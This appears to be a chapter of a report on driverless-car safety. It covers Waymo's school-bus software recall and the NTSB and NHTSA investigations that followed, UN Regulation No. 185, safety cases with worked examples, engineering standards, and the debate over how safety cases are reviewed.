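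These checks focus on avoiding collisions. In August 2025, Waymo released software that still detected and avoided people but no longer reliably stayed stopped for a school bus.

### The buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers must stop and stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault. The 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known example of the fault.

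The public learned of the problem from a video recorded in Atlanta. A Waymo car with nobody on board to supervise it drove around a stopped school bus, passing close to the children getting off on the right and then passing the stop arm on the left (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

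Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while studying a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. After testing the fix, Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one case, the car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the incidents came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet.

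The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure they would obey the law. Waymo said it believed the corrected software was already better than human drivers at handling stopped buses.

On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage, because all had received the new software weeks before. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

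The absence of collisions in 12 passes is weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, even if each pass had a 22% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of getting through all 12 without one. The real risk was surely far lower, because the cars could still detect children and brake for them, but the 12 passes add almost no evidence for this.

### After the fix

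Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's total had reached 23 by January, and that a district spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools, which recorded six cases, also asked Waymo not to offer rides at the start and end of the school day. On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation.

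NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of these incidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went past. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

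On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles and examines whether the recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will also assess what caused these later incidents.

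The fix may still have helped, because the period before it was short. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.8 while the fleet was growing. The real numbers could look better or worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, though a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited.

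The finding shows that the fix did not fully make the cars obey the law. In December, Waymo had said the fix "addresses this issue".

### Why staying stopped is difficult

The rule is easy to write down, and the software accounted for it, since the cars usually slowed or stopped. But they did not stay stopped, and two quite different causes of this are reasonably well established.

The first is the fault that led to the recall. Waymo's software is also designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, it sometimes predicted that the bus driver wanted to move and that the Waymo car was in the way, so it put clearing the way above staying stopped. Both goals are sensible, and they had not caused this problem until a change to the predictions brought them into conflict. Waymo's correction stops the software from putting clearing the way first.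 This explanation comes from Waymo, but the company had little reason to invent such an unflattering one.

The second failure is the remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and its software sent the assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant said no. A fixed rule of the kind Aurora uses would prevent the first failure, but not this one if the software relied on the assistant's answer. Nobody has established why the assistant said no. They may have had a poor view, or seen other drivers going past and assumed that the bus had finished. A human check is useful only if the human can see the situation at least as well as the car can.

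Other explanations are conjecture. No regulator has found that the cameras or the software behind them failed to recognise the signals, but perception may have played a part. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, other vehicles can hide a stop arm, and the car on Oltorf Street was apparently uncertain enough to request help.

The task may also be harder for a computer because it has to keep deciding whether to stay stopped, whereas a human driver decides to stop once. If a car waits 30 seconds and reconsiders whether to go ten times a second, it makes 300 decisions. If each decision has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly sending the car forward, the car would break the law at about 3% of buses. Keeping that below one bus in 10,000 would require an error rate of about one decision in three million.

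Real errors are not independent. A designer can also reduce the problem by making the car wait for clear evidence that the bus has finished. But if the designer requires too much evidence, the car may sit in front of a bus that is trying to leave, which the feature for priority vehicles was meant to prevent.

The most speculative explanation is that the system learned to pass stopped buses because it was trained on human driving. Human drivers do this too, as five did that morning. Urmson describes the same risk with stop signs. Nothing in the recall report or the NTSB's preliminary findings suggests that this is what happened here.

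### Other rules the cars broke

In June 2026 Waymo decided to recall its software again, this time because cars had entered freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA (2026), the software may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation resembles the school-bus fault, since a reasonable goal would again have outweighed a more important one. While it looked for the causes, Waymo shrank the domain in which its cars operate by restricting freeway driving.

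In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls.

Waymo issued two recalls on the same day. One was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.

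Waymo's crash comparison would not have revealed the freeway problem, because it covers only surface streets.

### How both records can be true

Waymo has an excellent crash record in Austin, but the city also has the largest number of documented school bus violations. Over 21 million miles there, Waymo had about 11 crashes with injuries, compared with about 68 expected for human drivers. None involved serious injuries, compared with three or four expected.

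The 23 violations don't affect these figures, because none of them ended in a crash. Even if passing a bus were dangerous enough to injure a child once in 1,000 passes, 23 passes would add only 0.023 to the expected number of injury crashes, too little to detect next to 11. The crash count measures the total harm from everything the cars do, and most of that has nothing to do with school buses.

The crash count omits cases where a car drives past a school bus's stop arm with a student in the road but hits no one. It can also include crashes that are weaker evidence of whether a car obeys the rules. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The count includes this crash even if no driver could have avoided it.

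A separate violation rate would help, but it would also need a denominator, the number of stopped school buses the cars met. In Austin, 23 violations would be a failure rate of 4.6% if Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses, or 0.23% if they met 10,000. Waymo could probably work out the number from its own recordings. Without it, outsiders can't check the claim that the cars handle buses better than people do.

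Even if that claim is true, it may not satisfy parents. For crashes, being safer than the average driver is a reasonable minimum, since the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a car with a human driver. But the school-bus law requires every driver to stop, even one who passes fewer buses than average, so that children can cross without having to judge what each car will do. The school district simply wanted the cars to stop, whereas Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses before deciding on the recall.

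A software fault can also spread across a whole fleet, while a human driver who ignores stop arms affects only one car. The August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars within weeks. The correction reached them just as quickly, which is an advantage of a fleet as long as someone notices the fault.

In Austin, people noticed Waymo's violations largely because the school buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. The school district installed the cameras to catch human drivers, but they also gave it evidence that did not depend on Waymo. Without them, the district would have had trouble showing that the violations continued after the recall. Very few traffic rules have cameras that record each violation. Nobody routinely records how much room a robotaxi leaves a cyclist, or whether it stays stopped when a police officer raises a hand.

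## UN Regulation No. 185: arguing that a driverless vehicle is safe enough

Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when American regulators opened their school-bus investigation. New international rules would make a company argue earlier that its cars are safe. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which several dozen countries agree on vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving. Under both, the maker of a driverless car must explain in writing why the car is safe enough, and an assessor examines the argument. The texts cover any car that can do all the driving within its operational design domain, including one that sometimes hands control back to a person.

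### One regulation and one template

Some countries approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The forum therefore wrote two versions of the rules, under two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how the two versions differ.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
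|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of parties | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which must accept each other's approvals | Gives countries a template, which each may or may not turn into national law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but with no legal force of its own |

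The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier date, reporting in June that the rules should enter into force in about a month.

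Because countries must accept each other's approvals, a maker needs to persuade only one authority. This saves repeated work, but if one country's examiners are lenient, other countries must still accept their approvals. ETSC, a European road-safety group, raised a related concern about earlier EU rules. It argued that an audit alone can't show that a car will obey another country's traffic rules, and that someone should test the car on that country's roads.

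The template takes effect more slowly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and explain in writing if it decides it can't. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the American law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its regulations. China has been more receptive. Its delegate told the forum's working party in January that China was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

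### What a maker has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to keep the car safe throughout its life, including how it manages risks, supervises suppliers and handles software changes. Auditors check this system because a good safety argument for one version of the car is of little use if the company can't keep it true for the next version.

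The maker then writes a safety case for the car itself and supports it with tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. It must also show that its simulator is realistic enough for the results to count as evidence. If the car is in a collision during testing, proposed guidance would require the maker to find the cause and, if the car contributed, to fix the problem before approval.

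After release, the maker has to monitor the cars. It must tell the authorities promptly about the most serious events, report other significant ones soon afterwards, and send periodic summaries. Each car carries a recorder that stores safety data.

The rules also set duties for the car itself. Under the draft that governments published in January 2026, the car must not cause collisions or unreasonably disrupt traffic, and it must obey traffic rules and react properly to priority vehicles. Duties like these can conflict, as they did for Waymo's cars at the school buses, so the safety case has to show how the car resolves such conflicts.

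The regulation sets few fixed tests. The Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The American rules for insulin pumps take a similar approach, requiring a maker to address every hazard but setting no glucose target.

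### How careful is a careful driver?

The car must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, but applying it requires somebody to decide what a careful driver could have done in a given situation.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h on a wet road, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

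| Driver | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver A | 1.5 seconds | 29.0 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h |
| Reference driver B | 1.0 second | 23.5 metres | Stops in time |
| Automated car | 1.3 seconds | 26.8 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h |

The automated car does better than driver A and worse than driver B, so it meets the standard only if the maker chose A. A careful driver might also have slowed down before the pedestrian appeared, but neither reaction time accounts for that.

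Under the proposed guidance on this choice, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a maker may compare its car with a model of a driver, as in the table, or with a description of how careful drivers behave, such as slowing down beside a parked van that hides a crossing. It may also combine the two, and the guidance does not favour either. The maker has to explain its choice and allow for national differences in driving.

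The car must also be free of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that "safety" can mean different things to different people, and the car industry defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk". GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE under which a weakness in the car's driving counts as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it occurs and how serious the results are within the car's domain. Braking a little too hard may therefore be acceptable even if it happens often, while failing to detect a child may be unacceptable even if it happens rarely.

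Frequency and severity still don't determine how much risk is acceptable. The industry standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. This definition depends on what people want, but it gives engineers no way to find that out. In practice, the maker proposes a limit and the assessor accepts or rejects it.

### A safety case for a crossing at night

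A safety case consists of claims, arguments that connect them, and evidence. A good one also records the doubts that remain. Here is a small invented example for a robotaxi on lit city streets with a 40 km/h limit.

The maker claims that at night the car yields to pedestrians at crossings at least as reliably as a competent and careful driver. No single test can establish this, so the maker splits the claim into parts. To yield, the car has to see the person early enough, realise that they may cross, stop, and wait until they have finished. It also has to slow down when it can't see well. The maker argues that if the car does all of this, the main claim is true.

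The next step is to make each part definite enough to check. This car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, so from 40 km/h it needs 5.6 + 12.3 = 17.9 metres to stop. The maker adds a margin and requires it to detect every pedestrian at 30 metres or more. Then it collects evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car sees a pedestrian at 30 metres | 600 approaches to a dummy on a track, with no misses | It might still miss one in 200, and the dummy never carried an umbrella |
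| It realises that the person may cross | 100,000 simulated crossings | Real people may be less predictable than simulated ones |
| It stops and waits | 200,000 meetings with pedestrians on real roads at night, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be 1.5 in 100,000, and the next software release may change it |
| It slows down when its view is poor | Track tests with glare and dirty lenses | The testers chose which kinds of glare and dirt to try |

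(The first and third doubts use the 3/n rule from the Waymo chapter.)

The maker still has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Suppose its fleet will meet pedestrians at night 10 million times a year. At 1.5 failures per 100,000 meetings, the fleet would fail 150 times a year, and if one failure in 50 injures someone, three people would be injured. The true number may well be zero, but the maker can't rule out three. If careful human drivers would injure two people in the same 10 million meetings, the maker has not yet proved its claim.

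It could collect more evidence, since 300,000 meetings without a failure would bring the upper limit down to two injuries. Alternatively, it could shrink the domain by lowering the top speed. At 30 km/h the car stops in about 11 metres instead of 18, and a slower impact does less harm. The figure of one injury per 50 failures also needs its own evidence.

The average failure rate may also not hold for every group of pedestrians. If one meeting in 100 involved a wheelchair user, the road tests included only 2,000 such meetings. Even if the car yielded in all of them, it might still fail to yield to one wheelchair user in 667. The evidence for this group is about 100 times weaker than the evidence for pedestrians overall. The European Commission has proposed guidance under which makers would test with a broad range of the people a car will meet, and explain how they chose the number of participants.

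Once the vehicle is in service, monitoring tests the safety argument. Injuries are too rare to give early warning, so engineers also look for near misses. The Commission tested two simple measures of danger on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is useful, but neither measure would have flagged a car that drove slowly past an empty school bus with its stop arm out.

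### Standards for different kinds of failure

Makers also follow voluntary engineering standards, which supply much of the material for a safety case. Each covers a different way the car at the crossing could go wrong.

| Standard | Question it answers | At the crossing | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could an electrical or electronic fault cause harm? | The camera fails | Second edition 2018 |
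| ISO 21448 | Could the car cause harm with nothing broken? | The camera works, but a dark coat blends into the road | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the machine-learned parts safe enough? | Few of the training images show people with umbrellas | 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | How should a maker design and check the whole automated driving system? | Seeing, predicting and braking have to work together | 2025 |
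| UL 4600 | Does the safety case cover everything it should? | Nobody has considered wheelchair users | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |

The distinction between the first two matters most for alignment. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a machine no longer works as its designers intended. The locks on the Airbus at Warsaw and the Waymo software at the school buses had no broken parts, so failures like theirs fall under ISO 21448, which treats a gap in the specification as a hazard in its own right.

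ISO 21448 also calls for an estimate of the risk that remains after makers have added all their safety measures. For a driverless car, this raises the same problem as the 275 million miles, which is that the distance is too long to drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested about as much road testing for cars that let the driver look away as for the best driver-assistance systems. But if engineers derive the requirement for the more automated cars as they do for driver assistance, the distance becomes impractical. Road tests alone therefore can't show that the car is safe enough, and the maker also has to rely on simulation and on reasoning about separate parts of the driving task.

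### Permission first, or questions later

Britain has based its own law on a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government must authorise a car before it can drive itself, and may do so only if the car can travel safely and legally. Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which is more realistic than requiring it never to break a rule. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

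The wording followed a long consultation. A joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales discussed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The report also discussed whether a standard has to be measurable and whether the risks would be distributed fairly among people.

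In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Those standards have to be objective enough for a manufacturer to test against. They cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet covers how an automated system drives.

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. Tesla certified it and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day into whether the car complies with federal rules, and would audit the "process and technical data" behind the certification.

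The audit covers compliance with standards that mostly assume a human driver. Tesla could pass it without showing that a Cybercab yields to pedestrians at night, or fail it over a missing mirror even if the car drives well. In a country that requires approval before vehicles go on the road, an authority would have checked both the car's driving and its compliance with the standards before the first ride.

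NHTSA knows that the old standards fit new designs badly. Its researchers have examined how 81 of the standards could apply, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invites comments on how makers can get exemptions for commercial use. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. Comments are open until July 2027, so American makers will have no federal duty to write a safety case for some time.

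One advantage of the American approach is that it avoids the kind of delay to safer cars that worried Bonnefon and colleagues. This argument is weaker for a company without a crash record like Waymo's, such as a newcomer.

### The dispute over safety cases

The main argument for safety cases is that no list of tests could cover a task as varied as driving. A maker that knows the tests can also tune its car to pass them. A safety case lets the operators of a motorway truck and a city robotaxi present different evidence. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run vehicle licensing in North America, supports rules that specify performance rather than design. Written reasoning also exposes assumptions. Anyone who reads the table for the night crossing can ask about umbrellas, which a certificate would not mention.

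But people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

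An independent reviewer could look for the missing doubts, and the draft UN rules require such a review. However, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that the draft didn't specify the reviewers' qualifications or whether they could work for the maker, which the Alliance wants to allow. It also claimed that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft intends. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, agreed that weak review was a danger, but it wants independent experts or the government to check each case so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations".

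Both groups also object that the "competent and careful" standard has no measurable pass mark. They are right, as the example with two reference drivers shows. The Alliance proposes relying on "unreasonable risk" until researchers find a better measure. That would make the standard vaguer, because engineers can at least measure how quickly a careful driver reacts. It would be better to publish the reference driver and let outsiders dispute it.

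The Alliance is more persuasive on absolute rules. A car can't guarantee that it will never cause a collision, since dirt may block a sensor without warning. Traffic laws also vary between American states and often call for judgement. But if a maker could break a rule whenever the risk seemed reasonable, it could defend driving past a school bus when no child was near it. The British definition, an acceptably low risk of an infraction, allows for error without letting makers choose when to obey the rules.

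Lawsuits may discourage companies from writing honest safety cases. The most useful part of a safety case is its record of doubts, which a company would especially want to keep from a jury after a crash. The Alliance warns that American courts could order manufacturers to hand over their safety documents, and it wants to stop opponents in court from using internal analyses as admissions of fault. Protecting these analyses might encourage honesty, but it would make it harder for injured people to learn what the company knew.

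The regulation has gaps, and work on them continues. In September the UK identified some requirements that the regulation has no provision for assessing. The working group lists remote assistance among the matters left out of the first version. This is the human check that failed when a Waymo car in Austin sent a query about a school bus. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, for which it is hard to argue for each part of a claim separately, the way the night-crossing case does. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and expects real-world results to be the true test.

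### What people want besides safety

The rules reflect a few preferences besides not being hurt. The car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. This rule protects other drivers from a car that never pulls into a gap. The UK proposed guidance explaining that other drivers may still have to adjust during ordinary driving, for example when a car joins from a slip road. The car must also respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic.

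After a crash, people also want to know what happened. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2021), described a scenario in which an empty driverless car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it. The agency surveyed people about what the car should do and record. The data recorder in the new rules and the duty to report partly provide for this. In a January 2026 survey by Consumer Reports, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

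Some preferences are still under discussion. Japan has proposed a lamp to show when a car is driving itself, and about 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making this visible from outside. An expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already listed animals' behaviour among the things a car may have to deal with. Others asked whether the proposal would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to return to the question in July.

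Courtesy, comfort and a fair division of risk are harder to find in the published requirements. A maker could meet the duties listed above with a car that passes cyclists as closely as the law allows. An assessor would then decide whether a careful driver would leave more room, and cyclists have no formal part in that decision.

The rules also don't settle whether a town wants driverless cars at all. A safety case can persuade an assessor that a car is safe enough for a street, but residents may have other reasons for not wanting it there. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 52% of American adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how driverless cars may use local roads, and 21% thought it should not. Carmakers want rules to vary less from place to place, because each difference adds cost and delay.
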